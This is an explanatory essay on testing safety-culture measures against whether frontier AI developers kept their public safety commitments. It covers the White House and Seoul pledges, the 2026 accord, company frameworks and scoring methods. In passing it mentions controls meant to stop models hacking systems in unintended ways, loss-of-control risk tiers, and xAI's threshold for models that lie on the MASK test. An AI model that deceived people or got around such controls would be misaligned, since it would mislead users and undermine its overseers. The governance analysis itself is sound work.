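# Public safety commitments kept or broken by frontier AI developers as a test of safety culture measures

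## What the commitments are and why they might reveal safety culture

Frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable of their time, publicly promise to test a model before release, report the results, and hold the model back if they cannot make it safe enough. Outsiders can often see afterwards whether a company kept these promises. That record helps people hold the companies to account, and it may also help them check whether attempts to measure a company's safety culture measure anything real.

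Suppose a researcher surveys 300 employees of a frontier developer, asking questions such as whether managers welcome bad news and whether staff would delay a launch over a failed test. The average answer is 4.1 on a five-point scale. That score could mean that staff take safety seriously, that they know which answers suit the company, or that the people who would have given low scores have resigned. A factory can check its survey scores against its injury log. For a frontier developer, the harm that matters most is a catastrophic accident, and such accidents are too rare to check scores against, so the researcher needs some other outcome.

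### Safety culture and its measures

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced it in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. In IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the group conceded that there was no consensus on what the term meant and defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues get the attention their significance warrants "as an overriding priority". Competing definitions remain, and RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a page from the British rail safety body, lists several, the plainest being "The way we do things around here".

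The word "overriding" matters in the nuclear version because almost everyone favours safety when it conflicts with nothing else. Under the 1991 report, a plant operator should put safety above production and project schedules when they conflict, and these conflicts make the operator's culture visible. For example, if an engineer discovers the day before a launch that a safety test was incomplete, the culture shows in what she does and how her manager treats her afterwards. Safety culture here means the shared values and habits that determine how much weight safety gets in such conflicts.

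Nobody can observe values directly, but the panel argued that intangible attitudes have tangible effects, which an assessor can use to test the attitudes themselves. It also foresaw a problem with simply asking people, predicting that everyone in the industry would respond to a description of good practice with "But this is what we do already".

A culture measure is a survey, interview study or set of indicators meant to gauge an organization's safety culture, such as a questionnaire on whether operators feel able to stop work without fear of blame. *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* (IAEA, 1998) sorts such measures by whether they capture behaviour, attitudes, or perceptions and beliefs. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes how the IAEA's review teams of outside experts combine methods. They watch procedures on site, read documents, interview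 and survey staff, and examine the organization's past decisions. The paper suggests that regulators could ask AI developers for the same kind of evidence, or for sufficiently high scores from independent assessors. Because such scores might one day help decide whether a company may release a model, someone should test how well they measure safety culture.

### Criterion and predictive validity

Psychologists have faced this problem with all kinds of tests, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sets out the standard procedure. The investigator gives the test, separately measures some outcome (the criterion) for the same subjects, and computes the correlation between the two. In the paper's example, an employer asks job applicants to manipulate blocks. He cares about something else, such as how well they would do the job, so the block test is useful only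 if it predicts that.

If the investigator surveys staff first and checks some time later whether the developer kept its commitments, a correlation between the two shows predictive validity; if both are measured at about the same time, it shows concurrent validity. Predictive validity is more valuable for a safety survey, because staff who have just watched their employer break a commitment may rate it lower for that reason. The survey results would then correlate with the breach without having predicted it. Surveying staff in January and comparing the results with commitments due between February and December avoids this problem.

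The criterion also has to be separate from the measure. Nuclear reviewers count past decisions as part of their assessment. An assessor who did the same at an AI company, and lowered its culture score because of its broken promises, could not then claim that the score predicts them.

### What the companies have promised

In July 2023, seven companies made the first large set of promises: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). Eight more followed in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

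The text itself, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. The companies agreed to:

- have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find failures, a practice known as red-teaming;
- work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could run;
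- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help users recognize AI-generated audio and images;
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
- give priority to research on societal risks;
- build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

These commitments vary widely in how easily they can be checked. The sixth is the most useful here because it calls for companies to produce a report for every significant new public release within scope. The report should include the safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

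Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than any already released, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 at the time. A model that only equals the best released one is therefore out of scope. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but the text does not specify whether one state's law would count. The Associated Press noted in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

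The second set came out of a summit in Seoul, and the UK government published it on 21 May 2024 as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The sixteen signatories were a more international group, with Mistral AI, Samsung, G42 and Zhipu.ai alongside the American firms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. These promises go further than reporting. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a safety framework stating at what point it would regard a risk as intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that point. Companies without a framework would publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

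A safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities and for acting on the results. The first appeared in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In most frameworks, the company names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, tests its models against that threshold, and commits to particular safeguards once a model reaches it. Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, for instance, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. At the next threshold, "Critical", the safeguards must be in place even during development.

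METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a comparison of these documents. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) reports that four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories from Seoul, for a total of twenty, and that twelve companies had published frameworks. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained conditions for halting deployment, and eight contained conditions for halting development. An outsider can count the signatories and the published frameworks without interviewing anyone.

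The last kind of document is the system card, which some developers call a model card. It reports a particular model's safety tests and safeguards, and companies usually use it to deliver the report they promised the White House. A system card is due each time a company releases an important model, while frameworks change only occasionally.

### What has become law

California, New York and the European Union have made some of these commitments legal duties. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, goes furthest in requiring companies to follow their own frameworks. Under the passage that METR quotes, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models, including how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. The company chooses much of the framework's content, and the state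 then holds it to what it wrote. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state.

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice gives companies a way to show that they comply. Measure 4.1 of the code requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

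The laws produce more documents and firmer deadlines, but they also make kept promises harder to interpret as evidence about culture. Companies that followed their own frameworks in 2024 did so by choice, whereas in California in 2026 a statute requires it, so a researcher who pools the two years is mixing voluntary behaviour with legal compliance.

### Why adherence might reveal culture, and why it might not

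Adherence is a practical criterion partly because the promises are public, as is much of the evidence on whether companies keep them. The promises also apply repeatedly. A developer that releases four significant models in a year gives researchers four chances to check whether it published a report, while there may be no catastrophes to study.

Anyone can see whether a company published a system card, but few people can see who has access to its model weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential, and that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts average compliance at 52% based on public disclosures, and recommends that companies disclose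 how they meet each promise in a form that others can verify.

A better reason is that some commitments are hard to keep. A system card takes staff time in the busiest week of a release, and a company that halts a deployment can lose a great deal of money and perhaps its lead over a competitor. Keeping such commitments shows something about the weight a company gives to safety, which is what the definition of safety culture is about. Promises that are easy to keep are therefore poor evidence, and an observer learns very little when a company promises to "prioritize research" and then does some research.

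The remaining reason is that the outcome is measured outside the survey, so employees who flatter their employer on a questionnaire don't change whether the system card came out on time. The approach also has some support in theory. Edgar Schein, a scholar of organizational culture quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, advised investigators to look for conflicts between the values an organization professes and what it does, and then to ask what drives the behaviour. He thought this was where the important parts of a culture lie. Such conflicts are unusually easy to spot when the professed value is a published commitment with a date.

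The main doubt is that a company can keep its word with a poor culture, or break it with a good one.

The first kind of company resembles what the IAEA, writing about nuclear safety, describes as an early stage of development, at which an organization treats safety as an external requirement and thinks mere compliance is enough. Departments do little more than the rules require, people who make mistakes get the blame, and everyone regards safety as "a required nuisance". Such an organization could have a perfect record of publishing on time. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) finds the same hazard in the history of industrial disasters, where people carried out risk management activities as an end in themselves, regardless of whether they reduced risk. Publishing on time may require only a competent legal department, and Senate Bill 53 gives companies a reason to have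 one.

Two hypothetical companies illustrate the second kind. Each has promised to publish a system card on release day, and just before release each finds that it ran a biology test on the wrong version of the model. One publishes the faulty result on time, while the other repeats the test and publishes the correct result nine days late. Delaying the model as well would have been better still. But a record of kept and broken promises would show only that the careless company kept its promise and the more careful one broke it. The IAEA observes that organizations with a mature safety culture look more to overall goals than to compliance with procedures alone, so such cases should not be surprising. A chief executive may also break a promise that nearly all of the company's employees would have kept.

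This problem is not fatal, because adherence can help test measures of safety culture without being the same thing as safety culture. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a questionnaire on attitudes toward the church, which its makers checked by comparing churchgoers with people who stayed away. Attendance is an imperfect sign of attitude, since some people go to please their families and some believers stay home. If the two groups had scored alike, that would have cast serious doubt on the questionnaire, but a perfect separation would also have been suspicious. Adherence can be used in the same way as church attendance. Its connection with culture should be loose, and probably looser for promises that the law enforces or that are easy to keep.

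Only data can show whether culture measures predict, even loosely, how well developers keep their commitments. A clear positive result, from a survey done before the promises fell due, would give the 4.1 some meaning. A null result would be harder to interpret. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two measures that should agree do not, the correlation alone cannot show whether the fault lies in the first measure, the second, or the theory connecting them. Here, the survey might be bad, the record of promises might be badly scored, or safety culture might have less to do with keeping promises than it seems.

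## Listing the commitments in a form that can be checked

To work out how often a developer keeps its promises, a researcher first needs a list of them, with each entry specific enough that two people checking it separately would reach the same answer. "Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026" is mostly specific enough, although they could still disagree about who counts as an auditor, whereas "Anthropic promised outside oversight" is too vague.

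Each entry needs eight fields:

- the exact words, copied from the original text;
- the date of the promise;
- the signatory, meaning the company responsible as well as the executive who spoke for it;
- the scope, meaning which models or activities the promise covers;
- the trigger, if the promise is conditional: the event or test result that makes it fall due;
- the deadline;
- the evidence that would show the company kept the promise;
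- an archived copy of the source, because companies can edit or delete their web pages.

Listing the commitments is mostly clerical work, but the wording and the evidence require judgment, as a recent agreement between the White House and six companies shows.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits". Each company committed to:

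- implement internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) and stop them from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways;
- empower an internal team to make sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- partner with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the controls;
- designate an independent committee of its board to oversee all this.

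Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. They also set no deadlines, so a company could have put off every item for years without clearly breaking a commitment.

On December 3, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report, quotes enough of the White House statement to draft the entries.

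| Item | Wording | Strength | Deadline | Evidence that the company kept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | "form an internal team" | Agreed | Dec 31, 2026 | The company names the team or its head, or the auditor confirms that it exists |
| External auditor | "hire an external auditor" | Agreed | Dec 31, 2026 | The company names the auditor and the auditor confirms it |
| Process for internal controls | Agreed to announce it (Reuters's paraphrase) | Agreed | Dec 31, 2026 | A public announcement that describes the process |
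| Minimum standards for internal controls | "committed to having in place" | Committed | Jan 31, 2027 | The standards themselves, or an auditor's statement that they existed on the day |
| Board committee reviews compliance | "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" | Aim | Jan 31, 2027 | A dated statement that the committee met and reviewed compliance |

With six signatories, the table yields thirty entries, of which twenty-four are firm and six are aims.

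Retellings can easily blur the difference between the two. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) says the companies "must" hold the committee's first meeting by the end of January. 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that draws partly on the American outlet Semafor, says they promised to set up the committee by then. A researcher working from either version could accuse a company of breaking a promise it never made. The News International also lists roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity, due in December, which the Reuters account does not mention. The roadmaps belong on the list only if the White House statement contains them.

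Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes the clause on hacking as a pledge that models will not access technical systems "in intended ways". The wrong word is presumably a typo, but it reverses the promise.

#### Splitting a promise into items

The White House statement mentions the internal team and the external auditor in the same sentence, but they need separate entries because a company could easily hire an auditor and never form the team. Any compound promise should be split this way if a company could do one part and fail to do another.

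The accord's first layer is harder to split. Companies will "implement robust internal controls" to monitor their models and ensure that the models do not hack anything. This could mean that each company promised to have controls with that purpose, or, more strictly, that it promised its models would never hack anything, in which case a single incident would break the promise. The first reading fits the grammar better, because the companies undertake to implement controls. The entry should therefore be about controls, and a hacking incident would be evidence about whether they were robust.

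Promises can also be split too finely. One analyst could get a dozen entries out of that one page, and the accord would then outweigh a safety framework that another analyst had split into five. Giving every entry the number of its parent promise solves most of this problem, because an analyst can then count either the parts or the parents and see whether the result changes.

Some promises are joint, such as the six companies' agreement to meet regularly to work out safety standards. If the meetings stop, all six have failed, so this promise can't help distinguish a company with a good safety culture from one with a poor one. It can stay on the list, but comparisons between companies should leave it out.

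#### Filling in the other fields

The signatory field needs a note when a company's name changes. Elon Musk signed in September as the head of xAI, but the December statement names SpaceX instead. WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, an Associated Press report, explains that xAI is now part of SpaceX. Without a note, the list would show one company as two and split its record between them.

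Nvidia is best known for its chips, while the accord concerns companies "training and deploying frontier models", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Researchers studying frontier developers could reasonably include Nvidia or leave it out, but they should decide before the January deadline.

The evidence field has a bigger weakness, because only the announcement of a process is necessarily public. A company can form a team, adopt standards and convene its board committee without telling anyone, and the quoted milestones don't require it to publish proof. If a company stays silent, the entry should be "unknown", and there may be many such entries.

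The meaning of "auditor" also needs settling in advance. In September the companies promised to work with an independent "auditor or evaluator", but the December milestone mentions only an external auditor. Anthropic had already brought in METR, and its announcement of this, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), mentions the accord. METR should probably count towards the milestone, because the December dates were meant to carry out the September text, which allows evaluators. The list should include this ruling and the reason for it, and the ruling should apply to all six companies.

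The list should also record what a company was already doing when it signed. The Associated Press noted that the companies had already taken some of the accord's measures in some form or had previously promised them. A company that already had an internal safety team in August keeps its promise to form one without doing anything new, so the kept promise is weak evidence of its safety culture.

An archived copy of the accord is easy to find. Trump posted the accord on Truth Social, his social media site, and the American Presidency Project at the University of California, Santa Barbara, also has a copy. Pledges that executives make on social media are more easily lost, so the researcher should save a copy of those the same day.

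### Aims, missing deadlines and conditions

An aim should stay on the list, with its own tally. Suppose a company's board committee first meets on February 10, 2027. The company has missed an aim, but it has not broken a promise. Dropping aims altogether would waste information, since a company that rarely does what it says it will try to do is probably worth knowing about. Counting them as promises would be unfair to the companies that chose their words honestly. (A company that states nothing but aims will never break a promise, a bias that needs its own correction later.)

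The hedge in the December statement also applies only to timing. The companies "aim" to have the board committee meet by January 31, but in September each company committed, without that hedge, to designate the committee. A company that still has no committee at the end of 2027 will not have met its September commitment.

Many promises have no deadline, including two of the most important of 2026. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X that the company would give outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access to our systems", according to The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026). The evaluators would verify that Anthropic follows its own safety measures, report on incidents and assess models' alignment during training. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that this was "a great idea, and we will do the same", and said more information would follow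 soon, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. OpenAI's entry has to include Anthropic's text, because "the same" can't be checked without it.

The researcher needs to split both pledges into a start and a continuation. For the start, the researcher can check every undated promise after the same interval, say twelve months after the company made it, and record either "done" or "not done by then". "Broken" would be too strong, because the company never gave a date. The researcher needs to check the continuation every year, because a check can only show that the company hasn't yet broken a promise of permanent access.

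On October 15, thirty-three days after the pledge, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, another Reuters report, describes the arrangement. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

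Excluding customer data and legal advice seems compatible with the "employee-level" pledge, since many employees at a large company can't see those either. Excluding model architecture is more debatable. Anthropic's October announcement also uses the looser phrase "employee-like", as does Amodei's account of the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The entry should quote both phrases and say which one sets the standard. The September 12 wording is the natural choice because it is the promise the public heard.

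The list should include only terms that the company itself offered. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and publish assessments promptly. These are sensible requests, and Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. But neither company had mentioned private interviews in its September pledge, so refusing to allow them would not break that pledge.

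Conditional promises are difficult to check for a different reason, because someone has to notice when the conditions are met. Some conditions are easy to observe. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that the August 2025 version of xAI's safety framework bars the company from deploying a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", but people will disagree about what is meaningful.

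For other triggers, the company alone judges whether the condition has been met. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei announced in November 2026 that Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training for its next flagship model until January. He added that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by then. Outsiders can see whether Anthropic extends the delay, but not whether it is satisfied. If training starts on schedule, the public evidence won't show whether Anthropic was satisfied and had no need to extend the delay, or was dissatisfied and broke its promise.

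A conditional commitment is listed as "not yet due" until its trigger occurs. Until then, it doesn't count toward the adherence rate, which is the share of a developer's due commitments that it kept. Otherwise, a developer could raise its rate by making many promises about situations that never arise.

### Writing the list before the deadlines

A researcher who waits until the deadlines have passed to list commitments will mostly find the ones that somebody had a reason to talk about. Suppose a company had twenty commitments fall due last year, kept sixteen and broke four. Journalists covered all four breaches, and the company publicized three of the commitments it kept. A researcher relying on this coverage would find seven commitments and calculate an adherence rate of 43%, when the true rate is 80%. The error will also differ between companies, because reporters watch some much more closely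 than others, and this can create or hide a link between adherence and the culture measure.

Existing trackers don't solve this. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs a dashboard called Watchtower that Gallagher describes as tracking changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. It is useful for finding breaches, but a list of violations leaves out the promises that companies quietly kept, so it can't be used to calculate how often they break their promises.

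Knowing the outcome also affects how people fill in the fields. In January 2027 the public will know which companies have named an auditor, and a researcher who thinks well of one of them will be inclined to define "auditor" generously. That temptation is weaker in early December, but it still exists because Anthropic's arrangement with METR was already public when the White House set the dates. The list should mark that entry as one whose outcome was partly known.

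Before any of the promises fall due, the researcher finishes the list, including the evidence fields and the rulings on doubtful terms, and deposits it with a public registry that stamps the date. This takes little effort, and the researcher can add new promises later as long as they have not yet fallen due. If the culture survey also takes place before the deadlines, neither the staff's answers nor the choice of promises can be influenced by whether the promises were kept.

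### When a company has two documents

Anthropic and OpenAI already had safety frameworks when California passed Senate Bill 53, but each wrote a second document to comply with the law. A researcher therefore has to decide which of the two contains the company's promises.

Anthropic's older document is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher says the original version required Anthropic to pause if a model reached a threshold without the matching safeguard in place. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause, so every entry needs a version number. The newer Frontier Compliance Framework appeared just before the California law took effect. According to Gallagher, it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding mitigations to them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a similar complaint from Nathan Calvin that the framework has no binding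 provisions on internal deployment, the company's own use of its models. If they are right, Anthropic's detailed promises are voluntary and its legally enforceable ones commit it to little. Gallagher and Calvin both criticize the arrangement, so the entries should come from the framework's own clauses rather than their summaries.

By contrast, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet the California law, adds some duties that are not in its voluntary Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), it commits OpenAI to assess every new model for four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The model receives a tier from one to three for each risk, and each tier has its own mitigations. The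 Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

OpenAI describes the relationship differently, telling Fortune that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. On that view, the newer document might contain few new promises. But a commitment to assign tiers is specific enough to check, and a promise should stay on the list however the company later describes the document.

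It is safest to list both documents, with a column for legal force, and to count any shared duty once. The main result for testing a culture measure should probably come from the voluntary document, since the company follows it by choice. The legal document is still worth including. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for companies of this size, so compliance may still depend a good deal on whether people inside the company care.

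The researcher has to choose which document to check against before looking at the results. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, it published an assessment under the Preparedness Framework and rated the model "Critical" for cyberattacks. It did not assign the model any of the tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework. Critics call this omission a violation, which OpenAI disputes. A researcher who picks the document after learning this can make the release look like either a kept or a broken promise.

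## Scoring whether each commitment was kept

When a deadline passes, a coder (the person who categorizes each entry on the list) assigns the promise one of seven outcomes, because many cases fit neither "kept" nor "broken". A safety report may come out three weeks late, or on time but without the promised test results. The company may have withdrawn the promise a month before it was due, or may never have said whether it kept it.

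| Outcome | Rule | Place in the adherence rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The company did what the entry describes by the deadline, and the evidence named in the entry exists | Due and kept |
| Kept late | The company did it after the deadline; the coder notes how many days after | Due, not kept on time |
| Kept in form only | The company produced the promised thing without something that the promise itself required | Due, not kept |
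| Revised before it fell due | The company changed or withdrew the text before the deadline or trigger | Left out, with its own tally |
| Broken | Evidence shows that the company did not do what it promised, or did what it promised not to do | Due, not kept |
| Not yet due | The deadline or trigger has not arrived, or the company does nothing that the promise covers | Left out |
| Cannot be verified | The promise fell due, but public evidence does not show what the company did | Left out of the main figure, then added back both ways to give a range |

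The rule for "kept in form only" is the easiest to abuse, because a coder who finds a safety report disappointing can always call it hollow. The missing part must therefore be something the promise required. For example, the White House commitments of 2023 include publishing reports with the results of adversarial testing. Wang and colleagues found that Amazon's technical report on its Nova models describes several kinds of red-teaming but leaves out the results. A coder who treats the report as one item would score it as "kept in form only". If Amazon had promised only to publish a report, even a thin one would have kept the promise.

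Withdrawing a commitment counts as a revision only if the company does so before the condition that triggers the commitment is met. After that, the company is still scored against the original wording. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, which counts as a revision unless one of its models had already met the old condition. Revisions need a separate tally because a company could otherwise keep a perfect record by withdrawing every inconvenient commitment before it was triggered.

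The hardest scores to tell apart are "broken" and "cannot be verified", since in both cases the coder may have searched and found nothing. Silence should count as "broken" only if the company promised to make something public, such as a safety report that it never published. If a company promised to restrict access to its model weights and has not mentioned the subject since, outsiders cannot tell whether it kept the promise, so the score should be "cannot be verified".

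### What a yes-or-no score loses

Three hypothetical companies each made twenty promises, all of which have fallen due, and each kept twelve on time. The first kept its other eight a week or two late, the second broke its other eight, and the third has disclosed nothing about its other eight, which all concern internal security. A yes-or-no score that counts only promises demonstrably kept on time gives all three companies 60%.

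The first company looks disorganized, though it may just be careful, for example if it delayed a report to repeat a faulty test. The second looks unreliable. The third company's true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 100%, and its 60% score mostly reflects how little it publishes.

The third company poses the biggest problem for testing a culture measure. If employees of secretive companies also give lower answers on culture surveys, perhaps because secrecy inside the company makes them suspicious, low survey scores would correlate with low adherence scores even if every company kept its promises equally well. Coders should record all seven outcomes, because an analyst can later merge them into two categories but can't undo a merge made during coding.

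### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues used yes-or-no scores in what they call the first comprehensive analysis of the 2023 White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the original text, and applied them to 16 companies, giving 480 scores. The companies were the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

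The researchers used only what the companies had deliberately published by December 31, 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses. They considered this fair because each company could control its own score by deciding what to publish. They first collected each company's main documents, then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to search for more on every combination of company and indicator, and checked the results. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they scored the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1.

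Two of the four authors independently scored all 480 combinations, and both gave a source and a quotation for each score. When they disagreed, all four discussed the case until they settled on a final score. A 1 meant the search had found company documents showing that the company satisfied that part of the commitment, and a 0 meant it had found none.

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points, or 13%. Results by commitment varied even more. The last column below counts the zeros in the study's full table.

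| Commitment | Indicators | Mean score | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% | 5 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 40 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 29 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 30 |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 31 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 31 |
| Reporting of flaws by outsiders | 2 | 34% | 21 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% | 37 |

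#### Promises that did not apply

The paper's abstract gives 17% for the security of model weights, while the full results give 23%. The entire difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company that the abstract counts among those that scored nothing. The full table gives Palantir all three points by default because, as far as the authors know, it does not develop frontier models. Those three points also account for most of the difference between the overall mean of 52% in the abstract and 53% in the results.

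Defaults also explain much of the high score for watermarking. Eight of the sixteen companies got full marks because they made no models that generate audio or images and so had nothing to watermark. The other eight averaged 84%. Under the seven outcomes, these promises would be "not yet due" and would drop out of the calculation. Palantir's score would then fall from 47% (14 of 30) to 30% (7 of 23). Anthropic's would fall from 80% to 77%, because it also received the four watermarking points by default.

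How the commitments are split into indicators matters less, but it changes the companies' ranking. Public reporting has seven indicators and the reporting of flaws has two, so counting every indicator equally gives public reporting far more weight. If all eight commitments count equally instead, the overall mean falls to 49% and Microsoft moves ahead of Google.

#### Silence and breach

The more serious problem is that a zero may not mean a company broke its commitment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the public reporting commitment included a promise to publish information, and that a company may have kept the others without leaving public evidence. Of the 224 zeros in the table, only 40 fall under public reporting. The other 184 concern promises that a company could, in principle, have kept in private.

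Some companies got zeros because they had disclosed too little to show that they had kept a commitment. Google got a zero for the security practices protecting its Gemini weights because it had given no information about them. Anthropic got a zero for limiting access to weights because its policy discussed access management without specifying that it covered weights. Salesforce also got a zero because, although it had conducted 19 internal red-teaming exercises, nothing showed that they covered the required risks.

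Some of the 184 zeros are stronger evidence of a breach than others. A program that pays outsiders to report flaws can hardly work if no outsider has heard of it, so a company's silence about one is stronger evidence that it has none. That evidence is still inconclusive, because Anthropic and Cohere both run invitation-only programs.

A score of 1 can also be too generous. Companies got credit for steps in the right direction even when their other behaviour contradicted those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation. All sixteen companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum simply because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute.

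The study therefore measures disclosure as much as conduct. Its clearest pattern is that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Forum members may take safety more seriously, but they also publish a lot about their models, and membership itself earned them points for sharing information. If a culture survey correlated with these scores, it might be predicting openness rather than whether companies keep their commitments.

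The scores are still useful for further analysis. Wang and colleagues published the reason for each score, so another researcher could sort the 224 zeros into breaches, unverifiable promises and promises kept in form only.

### Scoring the Seoul commitment

The main Seoul promise is easier to score because each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework by February 10, 2025. A company that had not published one by then broke its promise, whatever it did in private.

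Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker. Ten of the sixteen signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had fallen short on at least one component of the commitment. Six got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows only which developers had published anything. It must date from about the middle of the February summit week or later, since it includes the draft that xAI published that month. The outcomes in the last column follow the rules above.

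| What the signatory had published | Signatories | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Kept, if the contents match the promise |
| A draft framework | xAI | Broken at the deadline |
| A framework for AI that runs on devices | Samsung | Kept in form only, at best |
| A summary of its existing AI governance practices | IBM | Broken |
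| No framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | Broken |

By this count, nine of the sixteen signatories kept the promise if it was to publish a framework by the deadline. If it was to satisfy every component, six did, according to the Midas Project. At least three of the companies that published a framework, including Meta, must therefore have failed the stricter test. Meta's framework promises some security protections only as far as they are "commercially practicable", and people can reasonably disagree about whether a promise with that condition is strong enough to count.

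The letter grades are less useful than the count of failures because they combine whether a company did what it promised with how good its framework was. The Midas Project criticized the published frameworks for vague risk thresholds, so a company could publish everything it promised and still get a C for promising little. A test of a culture measure needs to score the strictness of a framework separately.

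#### xAI's late framework

xAI's February 2025 draft was eight pages long, according to 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*, which quotes a TechCrunch report. xAI then set itself a deadline of May 10 for the final version. *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reports, based on the Midas Project's findings, that xAI also missed that deadline. By August 2025 xAI had the version that contains the threshold for lying on the MASK test. If that was its first final framework, it came about six months after the Seoul deadline and three months after xAI's own. The current version took effect on June 30, 2026 (xAI, 2026).

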